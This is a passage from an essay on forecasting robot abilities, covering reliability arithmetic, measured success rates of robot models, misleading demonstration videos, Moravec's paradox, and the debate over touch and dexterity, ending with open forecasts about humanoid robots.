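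The analogy is a little unfair, because everyone knows that no tree reaches the Moon. Someone watching a robot fold its first shirt doesn't know whether more of the same work would be enough, and it is a mistake to assume either answer.

### Performance and competence

A robot's single success is persuasive partly because people judge robots the way they judge each other. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, distinguishes performance, doing one particular thing, from competence, the wider ability a person who did it would have. If a stranger folds a shirt neatly, we can safely assume they could also fold a towel, would notice if the shirt was wet, and would pick it up if it fell on the floor. A robot trained to fold shirts might do none of these things.

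Brooks's examples were about software. He argued that a chess program could beat any human player but couldn't explain why a move was good. Another program could correctly label a photo as a baby with a stuffed toy but couldn't locate the baby accurately enough to help a robot pick the baby up. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists the same confusion among seven common mistakes, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) considers it one of the four most relevant to the current excitement about AI.

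The distinction is sound, but the examples are out of date. AI models can now explain chess moves and mark where the baby is in a photo. Machines gained much of the missing competence within about ten years, so a machine's lack of competence today doesn't show that gaining it will take long.

The names researchers give tasks make the confusion worse. Mitchell uses computer scientist Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" for labels that describe a program as doing what its makers hope it does. When researchers name a test "reading comprehension" and a program does well on it, reporters write that computers read better than people. Robotics has the same problem. In one test in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), "table cleaning" means three fixed steps with a single arm, which is much less than most people mean by cleaning a table.

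### The arithmetic of reliability

A robot can be good at every step of a task and still often fail at the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability *p* once the earlier steps have succeeded, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
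| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right looks almost finished. But to complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, it must cut its failures from one step in 100 to one in 5,000. A short video would not be enough to show the difference. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot had reached the lower failure rate would take about 15,000 steps in a row without a failure, or 300 complete tasks.

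Even a low failure rate produces many failures across a large fleet. If a thousand robots each attempt 100 tasks a day and complete 99.9% of them, together they fail 100 times a day. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of each failure. If someone can fix each one remotely in ten minutes, the whole fleet needs about 17 hours of human work a day, or two to three people. If a failure means a broken window or an injured child, nobody could run the service.

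One good objection to this arithmetic is that failures cluster, while the table assumes that every home is equally difficult. If the robot never failed in 90% of homes but failed at one step in ten in the others, its average success rate per step would still be 99%, but it would complete 90% of its 50-step tasks instead of 61%. In the difficult homes, though, it would finish only about one task in 200.

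Robots can also retry failed steps. If a robot notices every failure and gets a second attempt with the same 99% chance of success, its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61% to 99.5%. If it misses one failure in ten, the rate is about 95%. Retrying doesn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as when the robot drops an egg.

### Measured success rates

Most robots in recent research run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. How well these models perform depends heavily on where researchers test them.

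These models are close to perfect in simulation. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 attempts (97.6%) on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a better training method had already raised an older model's success rate on the same tasks from 76.5% to 97.1%. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that robots had nearly learned to handle objects.

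Real robots do much worse. *LM-X* (2026) compares three models on seven real tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 36.4%, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 averaged 50.7%, and the paper's own model, which scored between 40% and 90% depending on the task, averaged 73.5%. All three had extra training on each task beforehand. Even the 90% is uncertain, because a robot that succeeds 18 times out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

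Unfamiliar homes are a harder test. The California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 of them on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The improvement is large, but the robots still failed to finish in 44% of trials, a rate that would annoy most families.

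A percentage can also leave unclear how many tasks a robot finished. *Beyond Data Scaling* reports 86.6% for table cleaning, but the robot earned a third of a point for each of the three steps it completed. Ten attempts contain 30 steps, so the score means that it completed 26. The four missed steps could have been spread over four attempts or concentrated in two, so the robot finished the whole task between six and eight times out of ten.

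*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes the most informative test, in which Siemens engineers trained a two-armed robot to pick a transparent bag from a pile and push it into a box. The bag held a cable and a manual, and had to lie low enough for the box to close flat.

The engineers practised in a laboratory first, then spent about two weeks in the factory, where they collected 2,535 examples, or about ten hours of movement. They also made the job easier by installing lights and fixing the box and bin in place. They gave up on having the robot shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit, as a person would. The model had no memory, which made repeated shaking hard to learn.

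The results still fell short of expectations. The engineers don't give an overall success rate, but their percentage breakdown of the failures fits 13 in each of the last two tests. The robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags in each test, so it probably succeeded about 57% of the time. The percentages would also fit 26 failures per test, but that seems unlikely because the team had required at least 70% success before moving on from earlier, easier rounds. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. The robot had often done most of the job by then, but the box wouldn't close.

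*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) distinguishes reliability from robustness, which are easy to confuse. A reliable robot gets the same result every time under similar conditions, while a robust one copes with changes such as a slight push or different daylight. Siemens's lights and fixtures reduced the need for robustness, which is sensible in a factory but means the result can't be carried over to a kitchen.

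Robots also have to keep working. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes running a robot continuously, usually for an hour, and counting an intervention each time it exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. That count is closer to what an employer needs to know than a success rate from separate attempts. A robot that does one job a minute with 95% success would need help about three times an hour if it couldn't recover by itself.

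Some robots have worked for longer. Physical Intelligence ran one making espresso for 13 hours, and another folding laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. *π*0.6* (2025) describes how they were trained. The robots attempted each task, and people marked the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing, and training then favoured actions that brought it closer. On the hardest laundry and espresso tasks, this training more than halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour.

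A robot can succeed in these tests without matching a person. The robot had up to 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt and put it on a stack, while a shop employee takes well under a minute. A robot could therefore pass every time and still fall far short of the laundry milestone in the 2016 survey.

These gains support a third objection to the arithmetic: failure rates may fall steadily enough to extrapolate. Figure's robots failed 44% of the time in September 2026. If Figure halved that rate every year, it would reach 1% in early 2032. If each halving took two years, it would reach 1% in 2037. Extrapolating is much better than guessing from a video, but it assumes that the last failures are as easy to remove as the first. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues against this assumption, because experience with driverless cars shows that coping with rare events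 takes more than extra data. Developers also need ways to detect when a robot is about to fail and to coordinate its skills over long tasks.

### How videos mislead

A genuine video can still give a false idea of what a robot can do. The simplest reason is that the company chooses which take to publish. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance of at least one success in ten takes. At a 10% success rate, the chance is still 65%.

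A video can easily hide how slow a robot is. At ten times normal speed, footage of a robot spending eight minutes on a shirt lasts less than a minute, and an editor can also cut the pauses. Research papers don't always help, since *Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that researchers measure speed in ways that can't be compared directly.

Remote operation is harder to spot. Siemens recorded its training examples by having people steer the robot's arms with a virtual reality headset. A video of such a session would look much like the robot working alone, but it would show only that the arms and grippers were good enough for the job. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. He also mentioned the prepared setting, a fixed table with a box that held only one shirt.

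Small choices by the person setting up the scene may also affect how often a robot succeeds. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which describes a public testing service for robots, compares three kinds of tester on two tasks. One had collected the training data, one had never seen the objects before, and one tried to raise the success rate, as a company filming its own robot has good reason to do.

Before using a demonstration in a forecast, it is worth asking:

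- How many times did the robot try, and how many times did it finish the whole task?
- Had it trained with these objects or in this room?
- Did anyone steer it, correct it or reset the scene?
- Does the video run at normal speed and without cuts?
- How long can the robot work before it needs a person?
- What happens when it fails?

If the company doesn't answer, the video is still evidence that the machine can make those movements, but very weak evidence about when customers will be able to rely on it.

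### When the first step did lead to the rest

Sceptics have made bad forecasts with this argument too. In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that MacHack, the best chess program he discussed, seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect from the limits of digital computers. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Simon had predicted this win in 1957, but he expected it to take ten years and it took forty.

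Chess programs already searched through possible moves, and the remaining work was mostly to search further, which faster computers let them do. By the 1980s, people also had a good way to measure progress, because programs played under normal rules and earned ratings on the same scale as people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. His prediction is only one famous success, but he had far better evidence than Simon did.

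By contrast, a 1960 forecast about machine translation was too pessimistic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could have enough knowledge of this kind, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "altogether". He was right that the problem was hard, and his colleagues did not solve it in the following decades, but language models now handle such sentences easily.

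His criticism of those colleagues holds up even though machines eventually succeeded. The early researchers built dictionaries and grammatical rules, while today's systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Because the solution came from a different method, extrapolating from the progress of the 1950s would not have given a useful estimate of when it would arrive.

Neural networks are the hardest case for the sceptics. In 1963 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the perceptron, announced a machine that would type out any conversation and expected it to work by the autumn. Dreyfus called enthusiasm for perceptrons "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". He had good evidence, since Minsky and Seymour Papert had found that perceptrons did well on simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder. Yet networks with more layers,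 more data and much more computing power now transcribe conversations routinely.

Brooks admits that in the following decades many researchers were sure that backpropagation, the main method for training such networks, had no future. He says they were wrong, but that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. That seems fair, since people in 1972 could see that Rosenblatt's date was absurd but couldn't have known whether his approach would eventually work.

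Sceptics have been wrong about physical tasks as well. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players. Papert was right to object, but his confidence would not have helped anyone predict the date either, since the robot came 56 years later.

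A forecaster can therefore sometimes tell the fallacy from sound extrapolation in advance. Extrapolation is much safer when the same test has been run several times on the whole task under normal conditions, and engineers know what causes the remaining failures. Chess met these conditions by the 1980s, but translation didn't in the 1950s, and household robots don't yet. Figure's 9% and 56% are results from two ways of training a robot, so they don't show progress over time. Repeating the test in new homes every year, with the same tasks and rules, would start to show it.

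## Why some physical tasks came sooner than others

Moravec's paradox is the best-known rule for predicting which abilities will arrive quickly and which will take decades. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

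Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argues that the human brain is superb at seeing and moving because our ancestors competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger. Arithmetic is new to the brain, which processes only about one digit a second despite having tens of billions of neurons. It is therefore easier for a computer to outperform people at arithmetic than at seeing or moving.

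Moravec used the retina to estimate how far behind robots were. The retina processes a million parts of an image about ten times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions to process each part once. Matching the retina alone would therefore take more than a billion instructions per second, while research robots before 1990 typically had about one million. This gap explains well why early robots could hardly see.

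In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) looked back at the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* and found that they had held up well with "one big exception": there were still no robots to help around the house. He expected small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005. The Roomba went on sale earlier, in 2002, because its makers left out the hard parts. It had no arms, and it didn't learn the layout of a home as Moravec had imagined such a machine would.

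Critics object that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the easy ones are boring and the hard ones seem hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, so the paradox would appear even if human and machine difficulty were unrelated. It also doesn't help predict when a hard task will become easy for computers. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly got much better at it.

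Critics are right that Moravec's paradox isn't a law, but it would have helped the researchers surveyed in 2016 make better forecasts. They expected robots to fold laundry decades before a computer could win the Putnam math competition.

Running is a bigger problem for the simple version, in which older skills are harder to copy. A robot has beaten the human half-marathon record, but no robot has been shown to fold clothes as fast as a shop employee. If the simple version were right, moving on legs should have taken engineers longer than using hands. By Moravec's own account, amphibians crawled out of the water 370 million years ago, while our primate ancestors appeared only after the dinosaurs died out, 65 million years ago. Fortune (2025) reports that speakers at a technology conference warned that robots capable of backflips often struggle with stairs. Both tasks use legs, so the age of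 the skill can't explain the difference.

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, offers a more useful version of the paradox, treating it as a shortage of data. People have put a lot of mathematics online, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and hardly anyone could describe it. This version can also explain why running came sooner, because a computer can generate the data for it.

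### How a robot learns to run

Several recent papers describe much the same method for training a walking or running controller.

1. Engineers build a software model of the robot and run thousands of copies at once. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 4,096. If each trial lasts 20 seconds, that many copies finish a million trials in about 81 minutes of simulated time.
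2. Fifty times a second, a small neural network reads the robot's tilt, its turning speed and the position of its joints, then sends a command to each joint.
3. The software gives the robot a reward for how well it is doing.
4. Training makes the choices that led to more reward than expected more likely, a little at a time so that one lucky trial doesn't change too much.
5. Engineers vary the simulated physics throughout, then copy the finished network to the real robot.

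The reward in step 3 is a formula. In *CoRe-MoE* (2026), the part for speed is

2 × exp(−|*v* − *v*\*|² / *σ*²),

where *v* is the robot's velocity, *v*\* is the velocity it was told to reach and *σ* sets how strict the test is. If *σ* is 0.5 metres per second, a robot moving exactly as told gets 2 points. One that is off by 0.5 metres per second gets 0.74, and one that is off by a full metre per second gets 0.04. The robot also gets 3 points for staying upright and loses points for leaning. It loses half a point for standing still when told to move, since otherwise it might settle for collecting the 3 points.

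Step 5 matters because no simulation is exact. Real motors are weaker or stronger than their specifications, and floors vary. A controller that copes with thousands of slightly different simulated robots has a good chance of coping with the real one. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) varied friction, weight and delays in the controls. In the hardest version, the simulated robots were also shoved every one to three seconds. They were told to stand still a fifth of the time so that they would learn to do that too. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

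Learning to sprint takes an extra technique, because a robot that keeps falling over at low speed never practises high speed. In *Push the Limit* (2026), one training trial in five began partway through an example of the motion the robot was meant to imitate. The resulting controller worked on a full-sized humanoid without further training.

Breaking running records takes suitable hardware as well as good training. In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) got a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to run at up to 3.3 metres per second. At that speed, 5 km would take about 25 minutes. The winner in Beijing averaged 7 metres per second, which also requires legs and motors that can sustain that speed for 50 minutes.

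### Why hands are harder

A running robot mostly touches just the ground, which is usually hard, with its two feet. A robot's hand touches many things in many places, and small errors matter more in handling them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

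Friction is one reason some physical tasks came sooner than others. To lift a 300-gram glass between two fingers, a robot has to press with a force of at least *mg*/2*μ* per finger, where *m* is the mass, *g* is gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. That is about 3 newtons if *μ* is 0.5 for dry glass, and more than 7 if it is 0.2 for wet glass. A robot that always pressed hard would hold the glass but crush a ripe tomato.

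Engineers can vary friction in a simulated kitchen, as they do in simulations of running. But a robot that can't feel a glass slipping may not detect how slippery the glass is until it's too late. A running robot's tilt and joint sensors, by contrast, detect immediately when a foot slips.

Soft materials are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A wooden block can rest on any of six sides, but a towel can crumple in countless ways, and a simulation has to work out every fold and every place where the cloth touches itself. Success is also harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as a neatly folded shirt, whereas a computer can measure a running robot's speed throughout every trial.

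Robot hands are another weakness. Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s that one German company sells in more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Tesla seems to have the same trouble, since its engineers still counted the hands among the hardest parts of Optimus in October 2026, five years after the company announced the robot. Wear may also undo some of a robot's training, because a worn fingertip grips differently from a new one.

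Without good simulations, developers have to collect examples on real machines, which is slow. According to the investment firm Cathay Innovation's *Robotics & Physical AI 2026 Sentiment Survey* (2026), there are roughly 300,000 hours of data on robots handling objects, compared with about a billion hours of internet video. The 4,096 simulated runners would complete 300,000 hours of practice in about three days of simulated time.

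### Is touch missing, or just data?

Roboticists disagree about whether more examples will be enough. Brooks thinks they won't be, at least not the kind that companies are collecting. In his September 2025 essay, he argues that people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

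He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She drops a match, can't pick it up, fumbles with another and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also points out that when neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text, people already knew how to record all three. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. The videos of human hands that Figure and Tesla use to train robots don't capture the forces the hands felt. He concludes that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity this way, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years off.

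The match videos are weaker evidence than they look, because the woman had relied on touch all her life and had only just lost it. A machine that trains without touch from the start might learn to use other clues. The woman also still managed to light the match, and a robot that works at a quarter of human speed can still be useful. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag without looking inside.

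The comparison with language is harder for Brooks to answer. Many researchers thought a machine couldn't learn language without experiencing the things words refer to, and Brooks admits that language models surprised nearly everyone, including him. Perhaps enough video will make up for the lack of touch in the same way. But language models had most of the internet to learn from, and there is no comparable supply of data for learning to use hands.

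In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, published 15 household challenges for humanoids, including using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. He chose tasks that he thought would push robots beyond cameras and simple grippers. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he expected robots to do the easiest within a month or two and the hardest within a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months, using robots with no force sensors.

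Holson's forecast was too pessimistic, even though it was about hand skills, which are expected to come late. He thinks cameras on the robot's wrists let it judge forces by watching things bend, as when a knife presses into bread. He had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

Holson forecast a set of demonstrations, though. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% on the tasks it trained for. It started with a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks, and most of the new tasks took under nine hours of additional data. A version without the earlier robot training succeeded at none of them. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, sock or lamp, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the data needed for a single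 task from nine hours to 900.

Physical Intelligence tried to avoid that cost with its next model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about five billion parameters, most of them in a model already trained on images and text. The network receives current and recent images from up to four cameras, along with the positions of the robot's joints. It plans 50 small movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the network plans again. The robots have simple two-fingered grippers.

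The model also learned from failures. People graded the training examples from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes in them. When the robot is working, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Another network can produce a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, as a goal for the robot.

In one test, the model had to fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its training data included examples of laundry folding only with smaller, lighter arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had an average of 375 hours' practice at steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

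The model matched people who were steering the same clumsy machine, so the result doesn't show that robots fold as well as people do with their hands. It also slightly supports Brooks's view, because if experts using those arms fail one time in five, better software may not be enough. The operators would probably have improved with practice, though.

Ai and colleagues also show that the quality and variety of training data matter, as well as the amount. Adding lower-quality examples of laundry folding could make a model worse if it wasn't given quality labels, while a model with the labels kept improving. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random fifth. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

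Another company, Sunday Robotics, has since done much better on laundry. Its ACT-2 model handled nine types of garment in 31 homes it had not seen before and succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts, according to the newsletter kylegetsiv. With about seven failures, the true failure rate is probably between 0.4% and 1.8%. The newsletter gives no folding times, so the result doesn't show whether the robot can match a shop employee, as the 2016 survey asked. General-purpose robots can still manage only seconds of work on tasks they haven't specially trained for, according to the same newsletter.

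Laundry is a poor test of Brooks's claim, however, because folding towels and T-shirts takes little force and only needs to be accurate to within 1 to 3 cm, as Holson had noted before any of these results. The tasks with keys and peanut butter are better tests, and there the robots did more without touch than Brooks's argument would suggest, but not reliably. Some evidence for Brooks's claim comes from Vulcan, a warehouse robot that Amazon presented in 2025 as its first with a sense of touch. Vulcan is among the few robots that handle thousands of different objects as a regular job.

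Finding keys at the bottom of a bag, where cameras can't help, would be a fairer test. Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do this. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis listed finding a phone in a pocket and starting a screw on the right thread among tasks still in research in 2025. If a robot with only cameras learns to do these things reliably, Brooks is wrong about touch.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

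Rivière and Denain provide the best survey of what robots could do at the start of 2026. In February they graded how well the best robot did each of 14 tasks. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or that people steer.

| Grade | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection | Roboticists put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99% |
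| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building | Self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at a Tokyo airport |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | Figure's humanoid sorted parcels for an hour with 95% accuracy, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | A robot threaded shoelaces with 83% success, about five times slower than a person |
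| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the other 11 tasks is, and it takes place in warehouses, where companies can arrange everything around the robot. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle elsewhere is that robots can't transfer what they have learned to new objects and places. Most companies had shown robots only in the settings where the robots had been trained.

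They consider speed less important. A robot working at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person in six hours and 40 minutes. Few people will mind a slow household robot if it finishes the laundry before they get home.

The grades depend a lot on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. A laundry robot was allowed to take up to ten times as long as a person, while a cooking robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. With a stricter time limit, laundry might have been graded one level lower.

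Some of the evidence also comes from companies and is hard to interpret. Dyna Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, reportedly at 60% of human speed. That is about one every 100 seconds, which would mean that a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin, and that seems too slow. Dyna's laundry business is more convincing, since it folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. But towels are similar to one another, so this is only weak evidence that the machine could fold a family's washing.

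### Comparing ten tasks

The table compares ten tasks on five features that could explain why some came sooner. The ratings are rough judgements. A dash means there is no dated forecast to compare.

| Task | Simulation | Contact | Surroundings | Cost of failure | Score | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a road race | Good | Feet on hard ground | Closed course | A fall | Time | About right |
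| Drone racing | Good | None | Known course | A broken drone | Time | – |
| Table tennis | Good | Brief, with a light ball | Fixed table | A lost point | Points | – |
| Warehouse picking | Fair | One item at a time | Arranged for the robot | A dropped item | Items picked | About right |
| Driving a taxi | Fair | None if all goes well | Mapped streets, unpredictable people | Deaths | Accidents per mile | Overshoot |
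| Building any LEGO set | Fair | Small parts, tight fits | A table | A misplaced brick | Matches the instructions | Probably overshoot |
| Folding laundry | Poor | Soft cloth | Varied | A crumpled shirt | Partly a matter of taste | Overshoot |
| Getting around any home | Fair | Doors and stairs | Different in every home | A fall near people | Arrives or not | Overshoot by Moravec, while Brooks's earliest date held |
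| Cooking | Poor | Food, liquids, heat | Different in every kitchen | Burns or illness | Mostly a matter of taste | Open |
| Caring for elderly people | Poor | A person's body | Different in every home | Serious injury | Safety, comfort, dignity | Brooks's earliest date will probably hold |

The first three tasks have nearly all the features that make a task easier for robots, and elderly care has none of them. A University of Zurich drone won 15 of 25 races against champion pilots in 2022, and Google DeepMind's table tennis robot followed two years later.

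No single feature explains the remaining differences in timing. LEGO assembly is easy to score, the setting is simple and mistakes do little harm, but robots still can't build whatever set they are given. This may be because the parts are small and fit tightly, or because few laboratories have tried hard. Driving involves almost no contact with other objects, but most of the dates promised for self-driving cars were years too early.

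Good simulation, simple contact and a clear score mostly affect how soon a robot can first demonstrate a task. The surroundings and the consequences of failure matter more for how long it then takes before people can rely on the robot. Driving fits this pattern well. Self-driving cars gave good demonstrations by 2007 but did not offer a public taxi service until 2020.

A robot's size also affects how much harm it can do when it fails. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because it puts a lot of energy into its legs to keep its balance, and the legs can hit someone hard if it falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy. Videos of small humanoids are therefore a poor guide to whether a larger one could safely lift someone out of bed.

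With only ten tasks, it would be easy to find a neat explanation that is wrong. Suppose that five tasks came early and five late, and that someone picks a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the reason. The chance that it will match the split with at most one exception is only about 2%, but if they try 30 such features, the chance that at least one will match is about 48%. Another weakness of the ratings is that anyone who makes them today already knows which tasks came early.

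A better test is to predict the order in which robots will master tasks they haven't done yet. If the five features matter, robots should beat people at more timed or scored athletic events before they can do most housework. They should fold towels in hotels before they handle a family's mixed laundry, and connect cables on a factory line before they rewire an old house. Many good videos of robots cooking should appear long before families trust a robot alone with a hot stove.

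Holson's second list, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, offers some closer comparisons. Its challenges include helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, taking out the trash, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Holson treats the table as the easiest of the three. But the robot has to walk backwards and open the door while holding its end of the table, and it probably needs to feel which way its partner is pushing. If touch matters as much as Brooks thinks, robots should be able to take out the trash before they can help carry the table.

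Washing a frail person should be among the last tasks robots master. If they were doing it in ordinary homes before they could assemble flat-pack furniture in a workshop, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

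## Forecasts still open in December 2026

One well-known robot forecast reaches its deadline in a few weeks. In January 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, claimed that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Huang's forecast of "human-level ability" is about to miss badly if the phrase means doing what an ordinary adult can do, which is the more natural reading. In September, Figure's humanoids failed to finish 44% of their household trials. If running counts, Huang was right by April, when a robot beat the human half-marathon record. He also has a financial interest in robots, because many of them run on Nvidia's computers.

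At the Davos conference in January, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He gave no date by which to check this claim, although it sounds like the opposite forecast.

### Homes, warehouses and hands

In 2022 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach general intelligence by the end of 2029, but Musk never took the bet. One of Marcus's five tests was whether an AI could work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

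Marcus would lose only if AI passed at least three of the five tests, and only the cooking test needs a robot. The other four are following a film, understanding a novel, writing long programs without bugs and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. He could therefore lose before any robot can cook. The Metaculus question is much more useful because it covers only the cooking test, which forecasters in 2025 gave a robot a 26% chance of passing.

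Professional forecasters disagree about warehouse robots. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have poor perception and dexterity. Both could be right, since Saloky is describing today's machines. A good test of "competent" is whether customers order more robots after using the first ones for a year.

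In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said truly versatile humanoids could still be five to ten years away if progress is slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that he expects such a moment in one to two years. The first forecast is more cautious than those of most company founders, though the condition about slow progress gives him an excuse if it is wrong. The second is almost impossible to score, because a "ChatGPT moment" could mean a robot that millions of people use or just one that impresses reporters.

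Brooks's two remaining dates for a robot that can get around almost any US home are no earlier than 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He didn't say what prices he meant by "expensive" and "affordable". This could matter because robot dogs that climb stairs already sell for a few thousand dollars. If better software let one of them navigate most homes in 2029, Brooks would be wrong about both dates.

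In March 2025, Brooks also predicted that the "deployable dexterity" of humanoids will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He will close the prediction on January 1, 2036. "Deployable" rules out laboratory demonstrations such as those with keys and peanut butter. "Pathetic" is harder to judge, since a factory owner might find a hand that works at half of human speed well worth buying even if Brooks considers it pathetic.

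The second half of the prediction has a loophole. Brooks writes that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". If safe humanoids arrive, he could say their mechanics are new. Someone should ask him now which leg and motor designs count as old.

### A billion humanoids

Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion. Bank of America projects 3 billion by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). The two projections are compatible, since the number of humanoids would have to grow by only about 12% a year between 2050 and 2060.

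Getting to the first billion is harder. If about 20,000 humanoids existed at the end of 2025, which is a rough guess, the number would have to grow by about 54% a year for 25 years. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate Brooks calls "very high" for a complex technology. Fast growth is easier from a small base, so the rate would be hardest to sustain in the later years. If each robot lasted ten years, maintaining a billion of them would take 100 million new robots a year, slightly more than the number of cars and trucks the world makes today.

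In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use comparable industries, factory construction times and the supply of parts to estimate plausible production rates. They suppose that robots can already do most manual work and that demand is nearly unlimited. Even then, companies would have to build each robot, whereas they can copy software.

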